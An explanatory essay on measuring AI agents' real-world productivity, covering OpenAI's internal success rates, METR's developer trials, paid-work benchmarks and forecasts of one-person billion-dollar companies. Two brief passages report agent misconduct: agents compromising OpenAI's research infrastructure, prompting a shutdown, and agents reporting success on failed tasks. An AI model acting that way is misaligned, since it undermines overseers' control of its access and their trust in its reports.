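Success rates generally rose, but the agents needed a lot of steering. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

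According to the November post, the rate at which agents succeeded on their own doubled from March to October for tasks of two to four hours and more than doubled for tasks of four to eight hours. The kind of work mattered even more. Two of the figures in the table come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the rest come from OpenAI.

| Task | Success without help |
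|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Broader categories differ less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. An average across all this work can rise simply because staff hand over more monitoring and less programming.

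Google DeepMind published a similar chart with Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. The Rundown AI reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. That rise looks much faster than OpenAI's, but the two companies are measuring different things.

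### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusts for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools.

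He then uses scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate the 80% horizon on METR's tasks. The result is 33 times longer than the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google, which implies test horizons of about nine and six hours. He also says the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates real-world task lengths by a factor of more than 100. But AI 2027 made that forecast on METR's scale, where it was already too high by four to five doublings, so the rest of the gap isn't a forecasting error.

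Naam's most important claim is that the gap between test results and real work is widening. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, agents would reach each level in real work roughly 20 months after reaching it on the test. If the factor keeps growing, the delay will grow too, and forecasters can't convert test results into dates for real work by adding a fixed number of months.

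METR and AI 2027 had both anticipated some gap, as Naam acknowledges. By his account, METR knew that an expert could be up to ten times faster than the people it timed. In the January note, Kwa had also warned that METR's horizons don't apply to every kind of task. The disagreement is therefore about how large the gap is and whether it's growing. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite, and people disagree about what this means.

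### How much of the gap is real

OpenAI describes its task lengths only as the time a human would take, and the size of the gap depends on which human it means. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own systems, 16 minutes corresponds to between 80 minutes and almost five hours on METR's scale, and the gap shrinks from a factor of 33 to a factor of about 2 to 7. If the estimates refer to a newcomer, the factor stays at 33. The range of 5 to 18 comes from one organisation's code, so it may not hold at OpenAI.

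Impossible requests can greatly shorten an agent's 80% horizon. Suppose that one request in ten is too vague for anyone to complete. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the agent must succeed on 89% of the others. With a curve slightly steeper than the one METR fitted for Opus 4.5 (β = 0.46), this divides the 80% horizon by almost three, but the 50% horizon by only 1.4. If one request in five were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall to zero, because the agent would have to succeed on every other request. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but it relies on a guess at how many requests were impossible.

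Errors in the estimated task lengths have a similar effect, as they do in METR's data. Estimates for real requests are probably noisier than METR's timings, so some of the gap at 80% may come from tasks whose lengths were estimated wrongly.

The two task-length bands OpenAI published allow a rough check on growth. The check assumes that success follows METR's S-shaped curve, and it treats every task in a band as having the band's middle length on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. In October the log-odds of success were −0.16 for the shorter band and −0.62 for the longer one, so doubling the length lowered them by 0.46. At that rate, the odds of success are even for tasks about a third of a doubling (0.16/0.46) shorter than 2.8 hours. The table gives the results for both months.

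| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months. Horizons on METR's recent tasks doubled somewhat faster, every four months or less. If GPT-6 Astra did most of October's work, its work-week horizon on TH2 was about 18 times as long as the 50% horizon at OpenAI. Differences between insiders and newcomers could explain this whole gap, but only if they are at the top of METR's range.

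The 80% horizon hardly grows, which fits Naam's claim, and the October figure happens to match his. But this row extends the curve more than three doublings below the shorter band, so small errors change the result a lot. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. Naam's widening gap may well be real at 80%, but OpenAI's figures for longer tasks don't support extending it to everything agents do. Agents seem to be getting much better at finishing long tasks some of the time, while failures on short tasks are proving harder to eliminate.

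It's also hard to know how much of the growth comes from better agents, because staff choose which tasks to give them. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's task mix changed, and that staff who learn what agents are good at will raise the success rate even if the models stay the same. The success rates could also understate the improvement. The September post suggests that staff were increasingly giving agents higher-level and longer tasks, so the tasks within each length band may have become harder. OpenAI could separate the effect of better agents from changes in the tasks by giving March's requests to October's agents, provided it can recreate the code as it was then.

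Forecasters shouldn't join the September and November figures into one series, because by Naam's account OpenAI changed its method between the two posts. September's success rates could include tasks on which a person stepped in, while November's headline rates leave them out. A chart combining the two could show a false drop. The rise from March to October doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from the November post.

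On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much tighter restrictions. Agents may have failed more often afterwards because they no longer had the access they needed. Naam's comparison from June to October spans this change, so the restrictions could explain some of the slow growth he found.

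Agents did worse on OpenAI's real tasks than their test results suggested. Even the most favourable corrections leave a gap of a factor of two, and the corrections can't all be at their most favourable values at once. For forecasts about work inside an AI company, OpenAI's data is a better starting point than METR's horizon. But the data covers only seven months at one company, and that company decides what to publish.

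### Work that needs judgement

OpenAI could establish the outcomes of its tasks, but METR's November update also looked at work for which this is much harder. In one exercise, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the exercise on designing AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the results useful.

Despite that verdict, models have made some progress. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These ratings can show that models improved, but they don't give a doubling time, and nobody knows whether the step from borderline to clearly useful is as large as the step from clearly below to borderline. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

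In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a whole research project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result.

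Two failures are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, since an agent that succeeded on 60% of such questions would still fail twice in a row 16% of the time. How these projects failed is more informative, because it shows that a benchmark that checked only whether the code ran could have passed work that experts in the subject rejected.

In interviews, OpenAI's researchers described a similar division of labour. They criticised the agents' research judgement and said that people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. This evidence is a few people's recollections, but it is a reason to doubt that judgement will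 permanently limit the agents.

### Two benchmarks built from paid work

Tests can include more realistic work if people grade it. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 did this and gave almost opposite impressions of how much paid work AI could do.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built *GDPval* from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief or an engineering drawing. Other professionals from the same occupation compared an AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI was reporting 83% for GPT-5.4.

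The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, consists of 240 complete projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including animation, architecture, video and game development. Human evaluators compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept them as at least equally good. The best agent at launch, Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached about 4%.

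The freelance projects' greater length explains only part of the difference. They took people about 29 hours on average, compared with roughly seven for a GDPval task, a difference of about two doublings. If success fell with task length as gradually as it does on the curve METR fitted for Opus 4.5, two doublings would lower a success rate of 48% to about 28%, which is still more than ten times Manus's score.

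The kind of work probably matters more. Most of GDPval's tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models can produce fairly directly. Many freelance projects need specialised software and the ability to judge images, sound or three-dimensional shapes, and METR had found that time horizons are far shorter when a model has to rely on what it sees.

The projects can also fail in more ways. A video with good pictures may be useless to the client if it is the wrong length, and so may an architectural plan that doesn't match the model of the building. In GDPval, the instructions and files usually narrow the job to one well-defined product. The professional who wrote the task has already decided what the client needs and which information is relevant, which is a large part of the work in many jobs.

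A forecast that AI would "match professionals on half of their work" by autumn 2025 could therefore have been nearly right when measured on GDPval and wrong by a factor of about 20 when measured on the Remote Labor Index. Neither result gives the share of all paid work that AI can do, because neither set of tasks is a random sample of the economy. GDPval leaves out physical work and most work that depends on talking to people. The Remote Labor Index contains only jobs that a client could hand to a stranger online, and it leans heavily towards design and media, where agents were weakest.

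## Predicting and measuring what agents do for one person's output

A success rate, even on realistic work, gives only the chance that an agent finishes a task. How much the agent helps its user also depends on how long the user takes to explain the task and check the result, how serious a failure would be, and what the user does with the time saved.

### The arithmetic of handing over a task

Suppose a task takes a person one hour. She needs 5 minutes to instruct an agent and 10 minutes to check its work. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and when it fails she does the whole task herself. Her average time is

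5 + 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 minutes

which makes her about 2.2 times as fast on this kind of task. With a success rate of 50%, the average is 45 minutes and she is only 1.33 times as fast. In general,

average time = i + c + (1 − p) × r

where i is the time to instruct, c the time to check, p the chance of success and r the time to redo the task after a failure. This is how her time changes with the success rate:

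| Success rate | Average time | Speed-up on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 min | 1 |
| 50% | 45 min | 1.33 |
| 80% | 27 min | 2.2 |
| 95% | 18 min | 3.3 |
| 100% | 15 min | 4 |

If p is below 25%, she would be better off doing everything herself. At 95%, instructing and checking take up 15 of the 18 minutes, so a more reliable agent could save her at most 3 more. Halving the checking time would bring the average down to 13 minutes, less than the 15 she would need with a perfect agent and a ten-minute check. METR's horizons can help to forecast p, but they contain no information about i or c.

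A quicker check will also miss more mistakes. Suppose the ten-minute check catches nine failures out of ten, and each one it misses takes up five hours later. At 80% success, the average time rises from 27 minutes to about 32. At 50%, it rises from 45 minutes to 57, which removes almost all of the time saved. Automated tests can't fully replace her check, since project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass them.

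The gain for her whole week is smaller than the gain on one task. If tasks like this one take up half of her 40 hours, the agent cuts those 20 hours to 9 at 80% success. She finishes the week's work in 29 hours, a speed-up of 1.38, as the bottleneck formula predicts. If she spends the 11 hours she saves on extra work worth half as much per hour as her usual work, the value of her week rises by only 14%. If she goes home early, her output doesn't rise.

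### METR's 2025 trial as a test of forecasts

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the METR trial in which AI slowed developers down. The 16 participants had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. These mature projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models at the time.

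The developers described each task before the coin flip, so the trial measured how long a fixed task took. Counting changes or lines of code could mislead, because AI can increase either without anyone getting more done.

Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts. They gave outside experts detailed information about the study and offered them up to $50 or $100 for an accurate answer.

| Source | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
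|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more (confidence interval 2% to 39% more) |

All the average forecasts were for a speedup, but the tasks took longer, and none of those forecasts fell within the interval. The machine-learning experts expected tasks to take 0.62 times as long, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long, an error of 0.94 doublings. This error is about as large as the one in the survey forecast of AI companies' revenue, but in the opposite direction.

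The developers were quite good at judging which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they misjudged how AI affected those times, and their view barely changed after they had used it throughout the study.

Earlier evidence gave the experts' forecasts some support. In one experiment, developers with AI finished a simple web server 56% faster. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a larger trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another big company, where the average gain was 26%. But the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing. All the developers in METR's trial were like these senior ones.

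The delegation formula helps explain why AI could slow these people down. Someone who knows a project well can do a task quickly, so r is small. An agent that lacks the project's unwritten knowledge fails more often, and its work takes longer to check. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. In the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled, the developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it.

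Inexperience with Cursor is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but they were slowed down about as much as the rest, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial was small, and the lower end of the interval for the slowdown is just above zero. It is good evidence that people can be badly wrong about their own speed-up, but it measured the tools of February to June 2025, so it doesn't show how much the agents of late 2026 help.

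### The follow-up, and why METR distrusts it

METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks in February 2026 (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI had no effect. The speed-up of about 20% that The Indian Express attributed to METR probably comes from the group of ten.

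METR writes these results as speedups of −18% and −4%, where the minus sign means less time, which is easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, describes the original group's estimate as essentially unchanged, although it went from 19% more time to 18% less.

METR's main worry is that some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

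Suppose, for example, that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI cuts the time by 10% on half of them and by 50% on the other half. The true average reduction is then 30%. If developers keep half of the second group out of the study, the measured average falls to 23%. It would fall further if the developers who gain most from AI also stayed out of the study.

Agents also made it hard for some developers to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of theirs.

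METR concludes that its estimates are probably lower bounds and that AI was likely speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls its data only very weak evidence for the size of the speed-up. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analyst tried to correct for the missing people and tasks and got a speed-up of 20%, up from 6% overall. The analyst deliberately chose values that favoured a high number, so the 20% is closer to a generous guess than to a central estimate.

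METR's research notes up to mid-November 2026 list no further productivity trial, but they do list a study of 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code, meant only to put an upper bound on the time saved. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a user study from July, found that coding agents improved productivity but harmed understanding. People who understand less of their own code may take longer to check and repair it later, and a study that stops when the task is done would not count that extra time.

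### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. (A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged.) Unlike many forecasts, his target had a date, a size and a rule for deciding whether the company had met it.

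He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the company set its target, active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 they wrote 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, and most of the rest of the gain came as use accumulated. The later gain is less certain, because developers may use more AI as a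 result of being more productive. Two stricter methods put the average gain at 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time.

When a company announces that it will count something, people may produce more of it. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that the developers didn't raise the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. They also didn't work many more days. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. These figures don't measure how much the added code was worth.

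The gain was 44% in projects created since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from chance. That fits METR's first trial, in which people worked on old and complicated projects. The company gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools, and spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months. He and his colleagues therefore treat their result as an upper bound on what a typical company would see.

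### Who checks all the code

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Even so, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author.

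The company didn't reverse changes more often than before, so there was no sudden drop in quality. The reversal rate wouldn't show slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* cites less reassuring data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, an analytics company. Review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

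Evidence from public projects is mixed on how carefully people check AI's work. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects, though maintainers may have looked at some without leaving a trace. In the projects covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed AI-assisted changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for who contributed the changes. Reviewing AI's code may also take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds, but a study by He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

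A forecast can therefore be right for one person but wrong for her team. In the 80% example, she saves 33 minutes per task. If a colleague spends an extra 15 minutes reviewing the result, the team saves only 18 minutes, but a count of her pull requests would still show the full gain.

### Why the gain shrinks between code and product

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the gain through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users at the time of adoption might have been using AI privately.

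Autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the number of projects developers worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by 30%.

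Comparing 180% with 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work on their own, since those agents can't release software directly. It is fairer to compare 140% with 30%, which is still a large gap. Counting only the agents that work alongside a developer, the amount of code rose by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

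Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by the work that people still do after the code exists, such as reviewing it, testing it and deciding when it is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other, and zero would mean not at all. For a single stage in which code and human effort have equal weight, the standard formula with this elasticity is

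output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3)

where a is the factor by which the amount of code grows while human effort stays the same. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited amount by no more than that. The equal weights are only for illustration. In the authors' model, several such stages follow one another, and some of the gain is lost at each.

Releases aren't a perfect measure of finished work either. A developer who puts twice as many features into each release has achieved more, but the count stays the same. Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the added apps were poor or people need longer to find them, and their data leave out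 software that companies build for internal use.

The 30% figure describes how people worked between 2022 and 2026. If agents get better at testing and reviewing, or companies reorganise those steps, releases could catch up with code. A forecaster who expects this should say which step will get faster, since more code alone would increase releases very little.

### Amodei's forecast about the share of code

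In March 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it.

The companies' own figures suggest that Amodei was right about the direction and too early on the date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That was eight months after the later deadline for 90%, at a company with strong reasons to use its own models. Anat Ashkenazi, finance chief of Google's parent company, said in February 2026 that agents wrote about half of Google's code, which engineers then reviewed. If Amodei meant all code everywhere, his forecast was probably further off.

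Even if AI did write 90% of code, as forecast, we could infer little about productivity from that share. Suppose a programmer writes 100 useful lines a day by hand, and now also has an agent produce 900 lines a day for charts and tools that she hardly needs. AI writes 90% of her code, but she gets almost nothing more done. If the 900 lines were as useful as her own and took none of her time, AI's share would still be 90%, but she would be ten times as productive.

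An analyst at Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive when AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people produce a lot of code of very low value with little effort. A reader objected that developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge. That is a fair point about bad code, but developers can also use AI to write good code for tools that nobody needs. The company that He and colleagues studied provides a rough check on the guess. By April 2026 it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written, and its output per developer was 1.46 to 2.09 times the earlier level, depending on the method. This range is close to the analyst's guess and far below a tenfold increase.

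The amount of code is more informative than the share. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic and assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding. In a simple economic model, their total output then rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

A rough figure from METR's first trial is that AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's for the same purpose. If that is right, the eightfold rise is really about 4.4-fold. With this adjustment, a more detailed version of his model, which lets AI speed up unimportant code more than important code, gives 1.84 to 2.08. His central guess is about 2.5.

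Kwa's model also conflicts with the low elasticity that Demirer and colleagues found. With an elasticity of 0.3, Anthropic's researchers would have to be coding about 114 times as fast as before and spending only 3.5% of their time on it, which Kwa considers implausible. Both results may be right in their own settings. A researcher who writes code for her own experiment can use it the same day, while a product has to go through several more steps before anyone can install it.

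### What people say about their own productivity

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. A person can honestly give both answers, because AI can save a lot of time on work that has little value. For example, it might take ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken a day, but the dashboard may not matter much.

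These answers may still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who like AI may have been more likely to reply. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

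The developers' estimate in that trial was off by almost 40 percentage points, but we can't correct later surveys by subtracting 40 points, because the error may have changed as the tools improved and people got used to them. Anthropic's poll with its twelvefold answer has the same problem, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that outsiders should ideally run such surveys. METR recommends asking managers about their employees, since managers have to decide whether AI is worth its cost.

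The respondents estimated that the value of their work was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026. They also forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Surveying the same people again then could show whether they report the increase they expected, but not whether their estimates are accurate.

### Which evidence can settle which forecast

A randomised trial is the best evidence of whether AI causes a person to get more done, and self-report is the worst. The table ranks the four kinds of evidence from best to worst and gives an invented forecast that each could settle.

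| Evidence | What it can show | Main weakness | Forecast it can resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether AI changes the time people need for fixed tasks | People and tasks that depend most on AI may be missing | Developers in the trial will need 30% less time with AI |
| Finished output | Whether more work reaches users | Other causes, and differences in quality | Developers who adopt agents will publish 50% more releases |
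| Activity counts | Whether people produce more code or changes | The added activity may be worth little | AI will write 95% of a named company's merged code |
| Self-report | What people believe and expect | The belief can have the wrong sign | The median answer in METR's next survey will be 2.5 |

The order would change for other questions. A trial of two-hour tasks can't show whether people start projects they would never have attempted without AI. A count of finished products is better for that. Activity counts are nearly useless for judging value, but they can be collected easily and often and don't rely on memory, so they can reveal a change in working habits long before a trial is finished. Forecasters make a mistake when they check one kind of claim with another kind of evidence, for instance by predicting that productivity will double and then citing a doubling of pull requests.

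Trials are also getting harder to run as the forecasts get bolder. METR has considered assigning whole developers, instead of single tasks, to work with or without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part. Higher pay would help, and the amount people ask for would give some indication of how much they value AI. In METR's survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay, and has suggested actually taking AI away from some respondents for a month.

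## Predicting company size, and the one-person billion-dollar company

If agents let each person do more, a company can manage with fewer people or take on more work with the people it has. Studies of individual productivity can't show which will happen, but the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have made predictions anyway. One of those predictions has a deadline of 31 December 2026.

### What Altman and Amodei predicted

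Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. He said AI would make such a company possible and that it "will happen". The remark spread in February 2024, but Altman probably made it in 2023, because *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?* (Confino, 2024) places the interview at a conference in September. In the longer quotation in Every's *The One-person Billion-dollar Company* (2024), he also expected "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations pretty soon". He gave no year for either kind of company.

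Creator Economy's *Claude 4 and 10 Takeaways from Anthropic's First AI Summit* quotes Dario Amodei as saying in a private press session in May 2025, "I predict we'll see a billion dollar company with 1 employee in 2026." According to traeai's *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*, he also gave that answer to a question from his colleague Mike Krieger at Code with Claude, Anthropic's developer conference, and put the chance at 70% to 80%. Willison (2025), in *Live blog*, dates the conference to 22 May.

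A third prediction dates from January 2025, when Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections* that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies".

By August 2025 Altman was saying that it was "probably possible now" to start a one-person company that would later be worth over a billion dollars (Fore, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman says in 10 years’ time college graduates will*). This claim is much safer because it has no deadline, and it would still be correct if a company started today took ten years to reach that value.

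### Why agents could make companies smaller

The simplest argument is that a founder who can give design, programming and bookkeeping to agents doesn't need to hire people to do them. Another argument goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why companies exist when people could buy every service on the market. He answered that buying has its own costs, such as finding a supplier, agreeing on a price and enforcing the contract. A company does a job itself when that is cheaper than paying the market price plus these costs.

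In an invented example, a company needs 400 hours of design work a year. An employee costs $100,000. Freelancers charge $60,000, but finding, briefing and checking them takes another $50,000 worth of the founder's time, so she hires the employee. If agents cut that $50,000 to $10,000, freelancers cost $70,000 in total and she uses them instead. The company then has one fewer employee, although freelancers still do the design work.

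*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when agents search, negotiate and buy on people's behalf. It predicts lower costs of searching, communicating and contracting, but also new problems. For instance, if every freelancer's agent can apply for a thousand jobs a day, clients will have to sort through far more applications. The chapter is mainly about markets, and it leaves the overall effect on welfare open.

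Coase himself saw that his argument doesn't settle how large companies will be, because an invention such as the telephone makes it cheaper both to deal with outsiders and to run a large organisation. Companies shrink only if the first effect is bigger, and the same is true of agents. In the example, an agent that lets one manager coordinate twenty designers could make it worthwhile to bring design back in-house and sell it to others.

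### One manager and many workers

Luis Garicano's model of knowledge hierarchies, published in 2000, makes this second effect precise. Workers solve the common problems themselves and pass the rest to a manager who knows more. Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share q of them, and the manager needs a fraction h of her day for each problem passed up. The number of workers she can support is

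n = 1/(h × (1 − q))

With q = 0.8 and h = 0.1, she can support 50 workers. If workers get better information and solve 90% of problems, she can support 100. Halving h would also give 100 if nothing else changed. But when asking is easier, the company has less reason to train its workers, so q falls. If q fell to 0.7 with h halved, she could support only 67. Making knowledge easier to acquire and making communication easier therefore have different effects on how a company is organised, although both let one expert's knowledge reach more people.

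A larger n means a larger company if the workers are people, but if they are agents, one founder could direct 50 of them and the company would still have a headcount of one. The model's prediction that output per manager will rise is therefore clearer than its prediction about company size.

The formula also assumes that workers know when they are stuck. An agent may report success on a task it has failed, so the founder has to check the successes too. If each check takes 5% of her day, the number of agents she can direct becomes

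n = 1/(0.05 + h × (1 − q))

which is about 14 instead of 50. Even agents that never failed would only raise it to 20 if she kept checking them. Founders who want to run a large business alone therefore need work that is cheap to check, or mistakes that they can afford.

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs added AI to this kind of model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In their model, if AI can work on its own, the most knowledgeable people gain most, because they can direct AI workers or leave routine problems to them. If AI can only advise people, the least knowledgeable gain most, because they get help that used to require an expert. Total output is higher when AI can work on its own.

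How much the AI knows also matters. In an earlier version of the paper, AI that knows about as much as a worker moves people from routine work into managing, while AI that knows as much as a manager moves them from managing into routine work. The one-person company is the extreme version of the first case, an expert managing only AI. The second case could produce large companies in which people work under an AI's guidance.

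Ide and Talamàs assume that computing power is plentiful compared with human time. That was only partly true in 2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic ran short of computing power after growing much faster than planned in the first quarter. When computing power is scarce, a large company that can sign a long contract for it has an advantage over a founder who pays for it by credit card.

Other advantages of size may grow as agents improve. If everyone can build a decent product, customers may choose by brand, and a company with millions of users has data that a newcomer can't buy. Regulators also expect someone to answer for what a company sells. Alex Gurevich, an investor Confino interviewed, thought software for businesses was a poor fit for a one-person company because customers would expect regular service and stronger security.

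### A version that someone could check

The phrase "a one-person billion-dollar company" is ambiguous about both the money and the headcount. "Billion-dollar" could refer to annual sales, the price someone paid to buy the company, or the value implied when investors bought a small part of it. "One person" could exclude or include contractors. Amodei's "1 employee" could mean a founder plus one employee, while Confino describes Altman's idea as a founder who never hires anyone.

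Valuation is too loose a measure for Every, which instead requires $100 million in annual recurring revenue, enough to make a company worth $1 billion at ten times revenue. The problem became clear in September 2024, when Reuters reported that Safe Superintelligence, a new AI research company with ten employees, had raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. This fulfilled Altman's prediction about ten-person companies within months of the prediction spreading, but the company had no product to sell and planned to spend part of the money on hiring, so its size was not evidence of what ten people could do with agents.

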